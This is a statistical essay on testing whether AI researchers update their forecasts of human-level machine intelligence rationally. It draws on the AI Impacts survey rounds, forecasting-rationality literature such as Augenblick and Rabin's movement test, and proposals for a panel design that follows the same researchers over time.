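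Their assumption of a common starting probability fits AI researchers poorly, because the FAOL curves that Adamczewski examined split sharply between zero and one. People who began with the same belief and updated rationally on different information would rarely split this way. If they had all started at 50% and moved to either 2% or 98%, Arieli and Babichenko's formula implies that on average 98% would end up on the correct side. Large camps at opposite extremes therefore suggest that the researchers began with different views or read the question differently.

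## Allow for news that reaches everyone at once

In the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, Google released Bard, and Anthropic released the first two versions of Claude. Grace and colleagues also list two widely signed open letters about AI safety and the beginnings of regulation in the US, the UK and the EU. Almost everyone who answered in October 2023 must have heard about most of these events. News like this moves many people's forecasts at once, so the 2,778 respondents are not 2,778 separate tests of rational updating. A larger sample would have measured the field's response to that year's news more precisely, but it would still have covered only one year.

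### Sampling error and the variation of news

A researcher's revision has a common part and a part of her own. The common part is the amount by which the news moves researchers on average. Her own part reflects what she alone learned or concluded, and it averages zero across the field. When the two rounds have different respondents, the variance of the measured average revision is

σ² + s₁²/N₁ + s₂²/N₂

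where σ is the typical size of the common part, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the answers in each round, and N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of respondents. The last two terms are sampling error, which shrinks as more people answer. The first term does not depend on the number of respondents. It shrinks only when an analyst averages over several revisions, falling to σ²/K after K of them.

The table below applies the formula to the 461 HLMI answers from 2022 and the 1,714 from 2023, assuming individual answers typically lie 30 points from the average. The two values for σ are guesses.

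| Respondents | Sampling error alone | Total, if common news typically moves forecasts 4 points | Total, if it typically moves them 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| As surveyed | 1.6 points | 4.3 points | 8.2 points |
| Ten times as many | 0.5 points | 4.0 points | 8.0 points |

The average probability of HLMI by 2047 rose by about 14 points, nearly nine times the sampling error, so chance in the choice of respondents cannot explain it. The rise is 3.3 times the typical total variation if σ is 4 points, which would be extraordinary, but only 1.7 times if σ is 8, which would be fairly ordinary. Grace and colleagues point out that the confidence band around their 2023 curve is narrower than the 2022 band because the sample is larger, but the 2023 band allows only for sampling error.

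We cannot estimate σ from a single interval, because everyone in it received the same common news. *Estimation with Aggregate Shocks* (Hahn, Kuersteiner and Mazzocco, 2015) illustrates the same problem with an example in which households divide their money between a safe asset and a risky one. The return on the risky asset is a shock common to all households plus a shock specific to each one, and its variance is the sum of the two variances. Households know this and invest cautiously. An economist with data from one period sees only the differences between households, so she underestimates the risk and concludes that the households are more risk-averse than they are. In simulations of a larger model of education and work, ignoring the common shocks produced estimates of risk aversion five to six times the true value.

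Economists often try to deal with common shocks by estimating a separate average for each period, but Hahn and colleagues find that this generally does not work. For the AI surveys, it would also subtract out each interval's average revision, which is the quantity being tested. Hahn and colleagues recommend combining data on many individuals with a long series over time, but the AI Impacts series is still short.

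### How many tests the respondents provide

Let ρ be the share of the variance in individual revisions that comes from common news. The number of independent revisions that would give an equally precise average is then

N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

If ρ is 0.1, 1,714 researchers are worth about ten. However many people answer, the figure cannot exceed 1/ρ.

Keane and Runkle (1990), in *Testing the Rationality of Price Forecasts*, allowed for this kind of dependence when they studied professional forecasters. *Are Economic Forecasts Rational?*, Runkle and Keane's explanation for undergraduates, defines a forecaster as rational if nobody could have predicted her errors from what she knew. But when an unexpected shock raises prices, nearly all forecasters err in the same direction. An analyst who treats their errors as independent will count one shock as dozens of separate errors. Keane and Runkle used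 a method that remains valid when errors correlate across people, and unlike most earlier studies they did not reject rationality. They also credit other changes, including testing individual forecasts instead of averages and comparing them with the first published data instead of later corrections, so allowing for shared errors may explain only part of the difference.

*The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026), a paper on prediction markets, follows the same principle. Its 484 observations of inflation forecasts at various horizons concern only 79 releases of official data, so it calculates standard errors by release. The AI Impacts forecasts for HLMI have three revisions.

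### Three moves in the same direction

The HLMI date moved earlier by one year, then thirteen, then five. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, independently of the others, all three would have gone the same way a quarter of the time (2 × ½ × ½ × ½). That chance would fall below 5% only with six or more moves.

Allowing for the size of the revisions doesn't make the evidence much stronger. The probability of HLMI by 2047 changed by roughly −1 and +14 points in the first two revisions, and the probability of HLMI by 2042 rose by roughly 7 points in the last. The average change is about 7 points, with a standard error of 4.3. A t-test, which compares an average with its standard error, gives a p-value of about 0.26. The test also assumes that news varies as much over fourteen months as over six years, which is doubtful.

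Equal odds of moving earlier or later are also an assumption. In the earlier example based on Yudkowsky's argument, rational forecasters had a 90% chance of a small move towards earlier dates, and so a 73% chance of three such moves in a row.

The odds could also lean the other way. Suppose that in seven intervals out of ten little happens and forecasters move their dates slightly later, while in the other three a breakthrough moves them much earlier. The chance of three earlier moves in a row would then be under 3%, and the record would look much more suspicious. Nobody asked the respondents which of these patterns they expected. The headline date is also a median year, which can drift even when forecasters update rationally.

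### The 32 repeated tasks

The narrower tasks seem to make up for the shortage of revisions. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the 50% dates for 21 of the 32 repeated tasks moved earlier and 11 moved later. If the tasks were independent and each was equally likely to move either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time. By this sign test, the result is not significant at the usual 5% level.

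A test that uses the size of the shifts looks more decisive. The dates moved 1.0 year earlier on average, with a standard deviation of 2.0 years. Treating the 32 tasks as independent gives a standard error of 2.0/√32, or about 0.35 years, so the average shift is 2.8 standard errors from zero (p of about 0.008). Grace and colleagues report a standard error of 0.18, which would make the result stronger still, but with their standard deviation, that figure would require more than 120 tasks.

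Neither test is reliable, because the tasks are not independent. One new language model can move many of the dates at once, and each respondent answered questions about four tasks, so one unusually optimistic person could make four of the dates earlier. If the shifts for every pair of tasks had a correlation of 0.1, the standard error would rise to about 0.75 years and the average shift would be 1.3 standard errors from zero. A correlation of just over 0.03 is enough to make the result insignificant at the 5% level.

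The dates are also biased towards moving later. AI Impacts kept all the original tasks in the survey, whether or not its researchers thought AI could already do them. Respondents' curves cannot place an event before the day of the survey, so a task that AI had mastered by 2022 would get a date of at least 2022 in that round and at least 2023 in the next. This may explain some of the 11 later moves. Excluding tasks that AI could already do in 2022 would make the comparison fairer and might strengthen the evidence for a general move towards earlier dates, but the remaining tasks would still not be independent.

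### How many revisions a proper test needs

If forecasters respond too slowly to news, each revision will tend to be followed by another in the same direction. The natural test is the correlation between successive revisions, which should be zero for a rational forecaster. Suppose the true correlation is 0.3, so that one revision accounts for 9% of the variance in the next. An analyst who wants an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, can calculate the required number of pairs with a standard approximation:

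1. Convert the correlation to a scale on which its sampling error is nearly normal: ½ ln[(1 + 0.3)/(1 − 0.3)] = 0.31.
2. Add the two normal cut-off values, 1.96 for the 5% risk and 0.84 for the 80% chance, to get 2.80.
3. Divide, square and add three: (2.80/0.31)² + 3, or about 85 pairs.

Collecting 85 pairs of successive revisions requires 86 revisions, and so 87 survey rounds. AI Impacts has run four. At one round a year, it would reach 87 around 2107, and the event being forecast may well have happened by then. The four rounds so far give three revisions and therefore two pairs, and a correlation calculated from two pairs is always 1 or −1, unless two successive revisions are equal, in which case it is undefined.

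Testing for a steady drift is no easier. If news typically moves the average by 8 points a year and irrational drift adds 3 points a year, an analyst needs about 56 years of data for the same 80% chance of detecting the drift. Surveying every month would not help, because each month would contain a twelfth of the drift and a twelfth of the variance, so the chance of detection would still depend on how many years the survey covers. More frequent rounds can help with the correlation test if slow reactions also show up from month to month.

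Delays make the shortage worse, because all the news between two rounds shows up in a single revision. Portfolio notes that the results of the December 2024 round were already more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them in September 2026. The next round will combine the responses to everything since December 2024 into one number, so nobody will be able to separate the response to one model release from the response to another.

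### When rational people produce a drifting average

Even if 87 rounds showed that average revisions predict one another, the individual researchers could still be rational because of dispersed information, where different people learn different things.

In the example from Arieli and Babichenko, private evidence raises the average forecast from 50% to 62.5% if the event is going to happen. If everyone then gets a second and a third piece of private evidence of the same strength, the average rises to 70% and then to 76%. Everyone follows Bayes' rule and no individual can predict the direction of her own next revision, but anyone who saw the average rise the first time could predict that it would rise again.

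Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, turned this idea into a test using forecast errors. Let x be the quantity people are forecasting, such as next year's inflation. Each forecaster receives a private signal, equal to x plus her own random error, and moves a fraction G of the way from her old forecast towards the signal. The less reliable the signals are, the smaller the rational value of G.

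1. Across many forecasters, the random errors in the signals cancel out. The average forecast therefore moves a fraction G of the way from its old value towards x.
2. The average revision is G × (x − old average).
3. The remaining error is (1 − G) × (x − old average).
4. Dividing the third line by the second, the remaining error is (1 − G)/G times the average revision.

If everyone had full information, G would be one and the average revision would be uncorrelated with the error that followed. Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimated the multiplier at about 1.2 for professional forecasts of American inflation, which implies a G of about 0.45. With that G, if the average forecast were 2% and inflation turned out to be 4%, a round of news would raise the average to 2.9% and leave an error of 1.1 points. They also found what they call information rigidities in international data and among people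 other than professional forecasters.

An individual cannot exploit this pattern in her own forecasts. When her signal leads her to raise her forecast, she does not know whether x is high or her signal was wrong, and the rational G balances the two possibilities. Errors in the signals cancel only in the average, so the average contains more information than any one person has. The same result follows if forecasters have perfect information but only some of them update each period. A multiplier of 1.2 would then mean that about 55% keep their old forecasts each period.

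Later results from the test are mixed. Fuhrer (2019), in *Intrinsic expectations persistence*, finds that individual forecasters anchor inefficiently to their past forecasts, and he rejects both versions of the rational explanation. He follows the same people over time, which the AI surveys do not do. A post about a working paper with the economist Roman Frydman, *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?*, concludes that they do not, after examining whether the relationship stayed constant between 1970 and 2021. If the multiplier for inflation changes over time, there is little reason to apply its average value to HLMI.

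Dispersed information plausibly explains part of the drift in AI timeline forecasts, because researchers work in different areas and see different results. It explains the events of 2023 less well, because ChatGPT was public. Rational people who all see the same public news respond to it fully at once, so it should not cause a drift that continues into the next survey round.

The survey results are also public. Grace and colleagues released the 2023 findings in January 2024, eleven months before the next round. A researcher who learned that her colleagues now expected HLMI thirteen years sooner than before could have updated immediately, and the old average should then not have helped to predict her next revision. Many researchers probably had something to learn from the results, because only 10% of the 671 who answered the question in 2023 thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical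 AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive, although forecasts varied widely. But some may never have seen the results, and others may have had good reasons to trust their own judgement more.

### What would make a thirteen-year shift judgeable

To judge whether researchers revised too much or too little in 2023, an analyst needs to estimate how informative the year's news was without using the revision itself. She can then compare that estimate with what Bayes' rule requires. Raising a probability from 36% to 50% raises the odds from 0.56 to 1, so the revision was justified only if the news was about 1.8 times as likely in a world where HLMI arrives by 2047 as in one where it does not.

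This is a modest requirement. A researcher could meet it if she thought in 2022 that such a year had a 50% chance of occurring if HLMI was coming by 2047 and a 28% chance otherwise. She would also have had to accept that her probability of HLMI by 2047 should fall from 36% to 28% if no such year occurred. Even a thirteen-year shift in the date could be a reasonable response to moderately strong evidence.

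The 2022 answers could provide a rough independent measure of how much the news justified a revision. If enough of that year's respondents also forecast narrower tasks, an analyst could divide them into those who expected HLMI by 2047 and those who did not. She could then compare the probabilities each group had given to what AI could and could not do by October 2023. If the early group had given twice as much probability to what happened, the news would justify a rise from 36% to about 53%. If the ratio was only 1.1, it would justify a rise to about 38%, and most of the actual revision would look excessive. The measure would be imprecise because respondents gave few answers about dates as close as 2023, so the analyst would have to rely on fitted curves. She should also treat related tasks as a single piece of evidence.

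Respondents' own accounts are weaker evidence. Most respondents in the 2023 round said that progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time working in it than in the first. That fits their earlier dates for HLMI, but enthusiasm could have produced both answers. Answers to another question count against a general rise in enthusiasm. The median probability that technological progress would speed up more than tenfold within two years of HLMI was 20% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even though the forecast arrival date changed. However, medians of rounded answers can hide small changes.

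Evidence from other fields suggests that very large revisions may overshoot. *Expectations Formation with Fat-tailed Processes* (2022) compares forecasters' revisions with their later errors. For small and moderate revisions, errors rise with the revision, a sign that forecasters moved too little. For very large ones the relationship reverses, as if they had overshot. The thirteen-year shift is by far the largest in the AI series, so it might also be an overshoot. A correction would have moved the date later in the next round. That round instead moved it five years earlier, but it had new common news of its own.

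An analyst should also apply any measure of the news to the years from 2016 to 2022, when the average probability of HLMI by 2047 hardly changed. If the news was weak in those years and strong in 2023, both the small revision and the large one could be about right. If the earlier news was already strong, researchers may have ignored it for years and then caught up in 2023. An analyst who looked only at the size of the 2023 jump would then mistake a late response for an excessive one.

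## Test the revisions of the same people

If the same researchers had answered the AI Impacts surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023, an analyst could see who was slow to react. People who ignored the earlier news and then caught up would have barely changed their forecasts between 2016 and 2022, then changed them a lot in 2023. People who overshot in 2023 would revise in the opposite direction in the next survey. A panel can distinguish these cases because it links each person's answers across surveys, which a series of averages does not.

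Following the same people also removes the composition effect and makes the average revision more precise. Suppose answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, and each person's two answers have a correlation of 0.8. With 250 people, the standard error of the average revision is 1.2 points. With two separate samples of 250, the standard error of the change in the average would be 2.7 points.

### One rule and four tests

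A rational forecaster's next revision averages zero whatever she already knows. So if f is any number that depends only on what she knew before the revision, the average of f × (the revision) must also be zero. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, call f an instrument. Each choice of f gives a different test. In the table, p is her probability before the revision.

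| Test | f | What the test can find |
|---|---|---|
| Average revision | 1 | A steady drift in one direction |
| Successive revisions | Her previous revision | Slow or exaggerated reactions to news |
| Starting belief | p | Low forecasts that tend to rise while high ones fall, or the reverse |
| Movement | 1 − 2p | Forecasts that move too much or too little for what people learn |

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a test in 1987 for forecasters who repeatedly predict the same event, which checks whether one revision predicts the next. Suppose the news of 2023 justified a rise from 36% to 50%, but a researcher closes only half the remaining gap at each round. She goes to 43% and then to 46.5%, so a revision of 7 points predicts another of 3.5 in the same direction. If a colleague jumps to 57% and then returns to 50%, his rise predicts a fall. The test requires at least three rounds,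 but it can be run without knowing whether HLMI ever arrives.

The starting-belief test needs only two rounds, and it catches cases that unlinked answers miss. In the earlier example where researchers at 20% and 60% swap places, linked answers show that those who started low rose by 40 points and those who started high fell by 40. Linked answers would also reveal that opinions had hardened in the example that passed the unlinked test.

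Like the tests on averages, all four assume that people's priors are well calibrated about news.

### Movement and uncertainty

The movement test is based on the idea that a person who changes her mind a lot should end up more certain. Augenblick and Rabin measure the uncertainty of a belief as p(1 − p), where p is the probability she assigns to an event. This is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and zero at certainty. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in the belief over all revisions. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

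The proof takes one revision, from p to q:

1. Movement is (q − p)².
2. The reduction in uncertainty is p(1 − p) − q(1 − q).
3. Subtracting the second line from the first and simplifying leaves (1 − 2p)(q − p). This is the excess movement.
4. When she holds the belief p, she knows the value of 1 − 2p, and her expected value for q is p. The expected excess is therefore zero.
5. The same holds for every later revision, so it holds for their sum.

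Consider a researcher whose probability of HLMI by 2047 goes from 30% to 50%, then to 40%, then to 60%.

| Revision | Movement | Reduction in uncertainty | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% to 50% | 0.04 | −0.04 | 0.08 |
| 50% to 40% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 40% to 60% | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Total | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.12 |

She has changed her mind three times and is slightly less certain than when she began. This alone is not evidence that she updated irrationally, because the news may have been that confusing. The equality holds only on average, so the analyst needs many such histories.

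Augenblick and Rabin work out how extreme a single history must be to count as evidence of irrationality. If a rational person starts at 50% and eventually learns the answer, her total movement, the sum of her squared changes in belief, exceeds 2.69 no more than 5% of the time. A researcher who swung by 20 points at every round would need 68 revisions to exceed that limit. No single history can fail the test for moving too little. In one of their examples, a politician wins an election unless he makes a gaffe, so each uneventful day raises his chances slightly. If he wins, a rational observer's belief will have risen to certainty in tiny steps, all in the same direction.

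The third line of the proof also shows that the excess is positive when a belief moves towards 50%, negative when it moves away, and always zero when the revision starts at exactly 50%. The average probability of HLMI by 2047 was 50% in the 2023 round, so an analyst would learn little from this event about anyone who started near that average. She would learn more from events to which most people give 10% or 90%.

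The movement test works however the rounds are spaced, because the equality holds for whichever dates the survey covers. A correlation between successive revisions is harder to interpret when one interval is six years and the next is fourteen months. The movement test does need a probability, however. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of reported averages, such as a mean arrival year that swings between 2040 and 2080, can be almost certain to occur under some source of news. An analyst therefore cannot call those swings excessive without knowing how uncertain the person was about the year.

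To compare the tests, Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters who start at 50% and receive 100 signals, each right 75% of the time. The table shows the share of simulations in which each test detected a mild fault, with 100 histories and a 5% risk of a false alarm.

| Fault | Average revision | Successive revisions | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts too little to news | 8% | 14% | 63% |
| Reacts too much to news | 3% | 14% | 62% |
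| Gives too little weight to earlier beliefs | 3% | 24% | 70% |
| Gives too much weight to earlier beliefs | 10% | 87% | 100% |
| Starts at 60% when 50% is right | 52% | 6% | 6% |

The movement test is by far the best at detecting people who mishandle news, but it is nearly useless for detecting people who started with the wrong forecast. The suspicion about AI researchers is that their forecasts keep drifting towards earlier dates. That is closer to the last row, so the average revision is the better test for it. The simulated histories are also far longer than any AI survey could produce.

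Augenblick and Rabin applied the movement test to 3,408 people who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Movement was 20% greater than the reduction in uncertainty, and 64% of forecasters moved too much. The tendency also looks like a personal trait. Among people who made an above-average number of forecasts, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half. The organisers paid people for taking part, not for accuracy, so some of the movement may have been careless.

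### What averages hide

Suppose a second researcher starts at 70% and makes the opposite revisions to the first, going to 50%, 60% and 40%. Each has a movement of 0.09 and an excess of 0.12. Their average is 50% at every round, so its movement and excess are both zero. A survey that reported only the average would hide both researchers' revisions.

The average of people's squared revisions equals the square of their average revision plus the variance of revisions between people. The average probability of HLMI by 2047 rose by about 14 points between 2022 and 2023, a movement of about 0.02. If individual revisions typically differed from that average by 20 points, the average movement per person was about 0.06, three times as much.

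An analyst can calculate the reduction in uncertainty without knowing who is who, because it depends only on the average of p(1 − p) in each round. Two unlinked rounds of the same population are therefore enough to work out how much rational people should have moved. Linked answers are needed only to measure the actual movement.

Averaging forecasts can also reverse the apparent bias. In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (2020), Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues studied 22 series of forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters and the Blue Chip survey. They used Coibion and Gorodnichenko's test of whether a forecast revision predicts the error that follows it, first on the average forecast and then on each person's own.

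For the average forecast, the result pointed to underreaction in 17 of the 22 series, nine of them significant at the 5% level. For individuals, it pointed to overreaction in 14, eight of them significant. When the average forecast of growth in nominal GDP rose by one percentage point, growth turned out 0.56 points higher than the new forecast. When one forecaster raised her own forecast by a point, growth turned out 0.22 points lower than her new forecast. But individuals also underreacted when forecasting unemployment and short-term interest rates.

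Bordalo and colleagues explain this by proposing that each forecaster responds too strongly to her own information, by an estimated 50% or so, and not at all to information that only others have. The average forecast then moves too little even though each forecaster revises too much. The same could be true of AI researchers. A survey average that keeps moving towards earlier dates would look like underreaction even if each respondent were overreacting to new information. Someone who saw only the averages would then advise respondents to revise more when they should revise less.

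Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in an experiment, and in betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If AI researchers behave this way, they revised too much in response to the minor news of ordinary months and too little after ChatGPT. Evidence from other forecasters that very large revisions overshoot seems to point the other way, although a large revision need not reflect strong evidence. Overreaction in quiet intervals and underreaction in eventful ones could cancel out in a pooled test, so the analyst should test the two kinds of interval separately.

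### Random error in the answers

People do not report their beliefs exactly. A researcher who believes 40% may write 30% one year and 50% the next because she was in a hurry, rounded, or interpreted the question differently. In a linked survey, this random error can look like irrational updating.

Write each stated answer as the true belief plus an error with a standard deviation of σ, independent from one round to the next. If the error in the second round is high, it makes the first revision too large and the second too small, because the second starts from the inflated answer. Successive revisions then appear to reverse each other. If true revisions have a standard deviation of τ and no correlation with one another, the measured correlation is

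−σ² / (τ² + 2σ²)

If τ and σ are both 10 points, the result is −0.33. If nobody's belief changes, it is −0.5. An analyst who ignored the error would conclude that researchers habitually overshoot and then correct themselves.

The bias can also hide a real fault. Suppose researchers react slowly, so that successive revisions have a true correlation of 0.3, and τ is 10 points. An error of 5.5 points would reduce the measured correlation to zero.

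| Test | Effect of random error |
|---|---|
| Average revision | None, if the errors average zero in both rounds |
| Successive revisions | Adds −σ² to the covariance |
| Starting belief | Adds −σ² to the covariance |
| Movement | Adds 2σ² to the excess of each revision |

In the starting-belief test, people whose first answer was too low by chance tend to give a higher answer next time, and those whose first answer was too high tend to give a lower one. If σ is 10 points and stated answers typically lie 30 points from an average of 40%, the answers of people who first said 10% will appear to rise by about 3 points even if nobody changed their mind.

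Augenblick and Rabin calculated how much error would account for all the excess movement among the geopolitical forecasters. For someone who believed 50%, the error would need a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, which they consider implausible. An error that large is less implausible for HLMI forecasts. A forecaster who updates a probability every few weeks probably remembers her last answer, while an AI researcher gives three answers about the distant future, years apart, and the analyst reads a probability for 2047 from a fitted curve. Rounding is a smaller problem. In their simulations it raised movement in some cases and lowered it in others, with no clear pattern. In one case, rounding to the nearest 10% raised movement by about 9%.

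The remedy is to measure each belief twice in the same round, with errors that are as independent as possible. Call the two answers a and b, with a number for the round:

1. Half the average of (a₁ − b₁)² estimates σ². If the two answers typically differ by 14 points, σ is about 10 points. The analyst can then subtract 2σ² from the excess movement.
2. The average of (a₂ − a₁) × (b₂ − b₁) estimates true movement directly, because the errors in the a answers have nothing to do with those in the b answers.
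3. For successive revisions, she compares a₂ − a₁ with b₃ − b₂. The second round's error no longer appears in both revisions, so the artificial reversal disappears.

A paired question can serve the same purpose as a repeated one. An error that inflates a forecaster's revision also makes her forecast too high, so Bordalo and colleagues checked whether her revision for one quarter predicted her forecast error for a different quarter. They still found strong overreaction. A panel survey of AI researchers could ask about HLMI by 2047 and by 2060, and check whether a revision for one date predicts the next revision for the other.

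The two probabilities must come from separate questions. If the analyst reads both from one curve fitted to the same three answers, any mistake in the answers affects both dates. A respondent who remembers her first answer and repeats it to seem consistent will also make the error look smaller than it is. Using the other framing the second time would make copying harder, and a constant gap between the framings cancels out of a revision.

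### The researchers who answered twice

In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues wrote to all 352 people who had answered a 2016 survey, and 84 (24%) replied. After exclusions, they could match 49 of the replies to the same person's 2016 answers. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), they said they believed this was the first time anyone had resurveyed the same people about AI progress. They also surveyed a new sample, inviting everyone who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018.

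| Group | Definition in 2016 | Definition in 2019 | 50% date in 2016 | 50% date in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same 49 people | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | Unchanged | 2062 | 2076 |
| Different people each time | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median person paid to do them | 2058 | 2060 |

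In a little over three years, the 49 people changed their forecast to a date fourteen years later. If fast progress regularly surprised researchers in those years, as the shift to earlier dates in AI Impacts' later rounds might suggest, their revisions should have moved the date earlier.

The evidence is weak, though. Zhang and colleagues found no statistically significant change in either the group's combined curve or the average individual's forecast. If individual revisions typically differ from the average by 20 points, the margin of error for 49 people is nearly six points either way, so only a large shift would have been detectable.

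They also tested each framing separately, using a test that ranks people's changes by size and checks whether increases and decreases balance. The p-value was 0.03 for the fixed-years group and 0.86 for the fixed-probabilities group. With two independent tests, the chance that at least one gives a p-value of 0.03 or lower is about 6% if nothing has changed. A real change of opinion should have appeared in both groups, since people were randomly assigned to a framing.

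The test probably used the answers as people gave them, in years from the survey. If so, the p-values test whether people's answers changed, not whether their beliefs did, because the same answer refers to a date about three years later in the second survey.

The comparison with the new sample is also imperfect, because the new respondents were given a definition that is easier to meet, which should make their date earlier. Under the original definition, their date might well have been later than 2060 and closer to the panel's 2076. Part of the apparent stability between 2058 and 2060 may therefore come from a change of definition that offset a change of opinion. All four dates also come from a different method from the one AI Impacts uses. Zhang and colleagues took the median shape and the median scale of people's gamma curves, and a date calculated this way can shift on average even when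 people revise their forecasts perfectly rationally.

The 49 differed from the 2016 respondents as a whole. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia made up 14% of those who replied and 29% of those who did not, and this group had given earlier dates. This may help explain why the date the panel gave in 2016 was four years later than the full sample's. The difference in who replied cannot explain the move to 2076, because the same people gave both answers.

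The two groups also diverged on narrower milestones, such as writing a bestselling novel or folding laundry. The new sample gave earlier dates than the 2016 sample for 13 of 18 milestones. The panel members showed no significant change overall, though those in the fixed-probabilities group gave longer times in 2019 than in 2016 (p = 0.041). In 2016 the question was when a milestone would be feasible, whereas in 2019 it was when someone would achieve it and make it public, which should come later. This change makes the new sample's earlier dates more striking, but it might account for the panel's longer times. Newcomers may have been more optimistic than people who had already been in the field, but the evidence is weak because every milestone had fewer than ten matched pairs.

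Unlike HLMI, some milestones have already happened, so an analyst can compare errors with revisions, as Bordalo and colleagues did. In 2016, respondents gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform professional testers on all Atari games by late 2033. In 2019 they moved that date to 2024, and in March 2020 DeepMind published a system that beat the human benchmark. The revision was in the right direction but too small. Not every forecast was too late, since the 2016 respondents expected about four milestones to be reached by January 2022, and two were.

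### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is larger and answers questions much more often, every month. Its first waves, in 2025, included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Most waves cover new subjects, but the eighth, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, was the first to repeat a question from the first wave, nine months after members had first answered it.

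The question is how much impact AI will have had by 2040, on a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Members divide their probability among the levels.

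Of the experts and superforecasters, 264 completed both waves. The institute gives no retention rate, but this is about two-thirds of the 399 people in those groups in the first waves. The expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among matched experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among matched superforecasters. The public's rose from 7.18 to 7.25. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15% raised it by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one level.

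These figures can be used to test the average revision because they are averages of the same people's expectations for one quantity at one date. Rational revisions should leave them unchanged on average. The reported shares imply that individual revisions had a standard deviation of roughly 0.9 levels. At least 204 of the 264 must be experts, so the standard error of their average revision is at most about 0.06. The average rose by 0.20, about three times that, so chance in who answered is unlikely to explain the rise. The members did revise upwards, but nine months of shared news could have justified it.

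The institute also reports which level each person rates most probable. Among matched experts, the share choosing a technology of the century grew from 38% to 53%. This change is more striking but less useful for testing, because a small shift in probability can change which level a person ranks first.

Since members state a probability for every level, the institute could also run the movement test on this question. Augenblick and Rabin show that the equality holds for movement and uncertainty summed over all possible outcomes. Suppose a member gives 40%, 40% and 20% to levels 7, 8 and 9, then nine months later gives 20%, 50% and 30%. Her movement is 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.06. Her total uncertainty falls from 0.64 to 0.62, so her movement exceeds the fall in uncertainty by 0.04. The calculation needs each member's answers, because the published averages don't show how much each member moved.

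The institute's report on the same wave doesn't show how each member's forecast of arrival dates changed, even though its title refers to updated timelines. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Members gave the probability that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year they expect this to happen if it does. The median probability was 80% among both experts and superforecasters, and the median year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

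An expert who gave both median answers would put the probability of AGI by 2050 at 40%, half of 80%. That probability, unlike the conditional median year, is suitable for testing if the institute asks again. The event also depends on the panel's future opinion. If the institute recruits many new members, the later question will be about a different group's judgement, and a member could rationally change her answer for that reason alone.

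The panel and the 2019 study cannot yet be combined into one history because they cover different people and events. The AI Futures Project has a longer record, but it covers only two forecasters' median dates.

### One average revision per interval

Everyone in the institute's panel lived through the same nine months of news, so linking their answers still yields only one average revision, however precisely the institute measures it. Augenblick and Rabin had the same problem with their geopolitical forecasters, and they calculated standard errors that allow for correlation within each person and within each event. But they had 291 events, while a panel that asked only about HLMI would have one.

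News that reaches everyone can distort the movement test too. In 2022 the average probability of HLMI by 2047 was about 36%. If all the researchers had then raised their forecasts by 14 points, the average excess movement would have been (1 − 0.72) × 0.14, or about 0.04, which is twice the movement. The test would clearly show excess movement, although the group might have responded correctly to an unusually encouraging year. A discouraging year of the same size would have produced an excess of −0.04. These excesses cancel only over many intervals or many unrelated events.

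Comparing people with one another to remove the common news creates a different error. An analyst might ask, for example, whether those who revised upwards more than average in one interval also did so in the next. In the earlier two-report example, researchers who have moved from 40% to either 60% or 20% all end up at 36% once they have read both reports. Compared with the average, those who first rose by 20 points then fall by 20, and the others do the reverse, even though every revision followed Bayes' rule.

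The matched members of the institute's panel converged slightly in this way. Superforecasters started 0.36 levels below the experts and ended 0.17 below them. They may have learned something from the experts' published forecasts, or they may have been too cautious at first and then caught up. Two waves are not enough to tell which explanation is right, even with a hundred times as many members answering in the same two months.

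## Design a panel of AI researchers

AI Impacts already has HLMI forecasts from more than two thousand researchers. If it asked the same people again, their old answers would become the first round of a panel, and one new survey would produce hundreds of individual revisions.

### Whom to follow

Zhang and colleagues' 2019 study matched 49 of the 352 researchers who had answered in 2016, or 14%, which gives a rough idea of how many people would return. At that rate, about 390 of the 2,778 respondents from 2023 would return, including about 240 of the 1,714 who answered the HLMI question. The HLMI estimate may be slightly low, because the 2016 survey also asked only part of its sample the HLMI question. The 49 are 19% of the 259 people who answered it, and that rate would give about 325. The 2023 survey is now three years old, close to the gap in the 2019 study, and each further year will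 probably reduce the number who return as people change jobs and email addresses.

In 2022, AI Impacts contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 survey and gave them the questions they had answered before instead of assigning new ones at random. Repeating the questions lets researchers compare more people's forecasts. About 62% of respondents in 2023 answered the HLMI question. If questions were randomly reassigned at that rate, only about 38% of people who answered two rounds would forecast HLMI in both, and only half of those would get the same framing twice.

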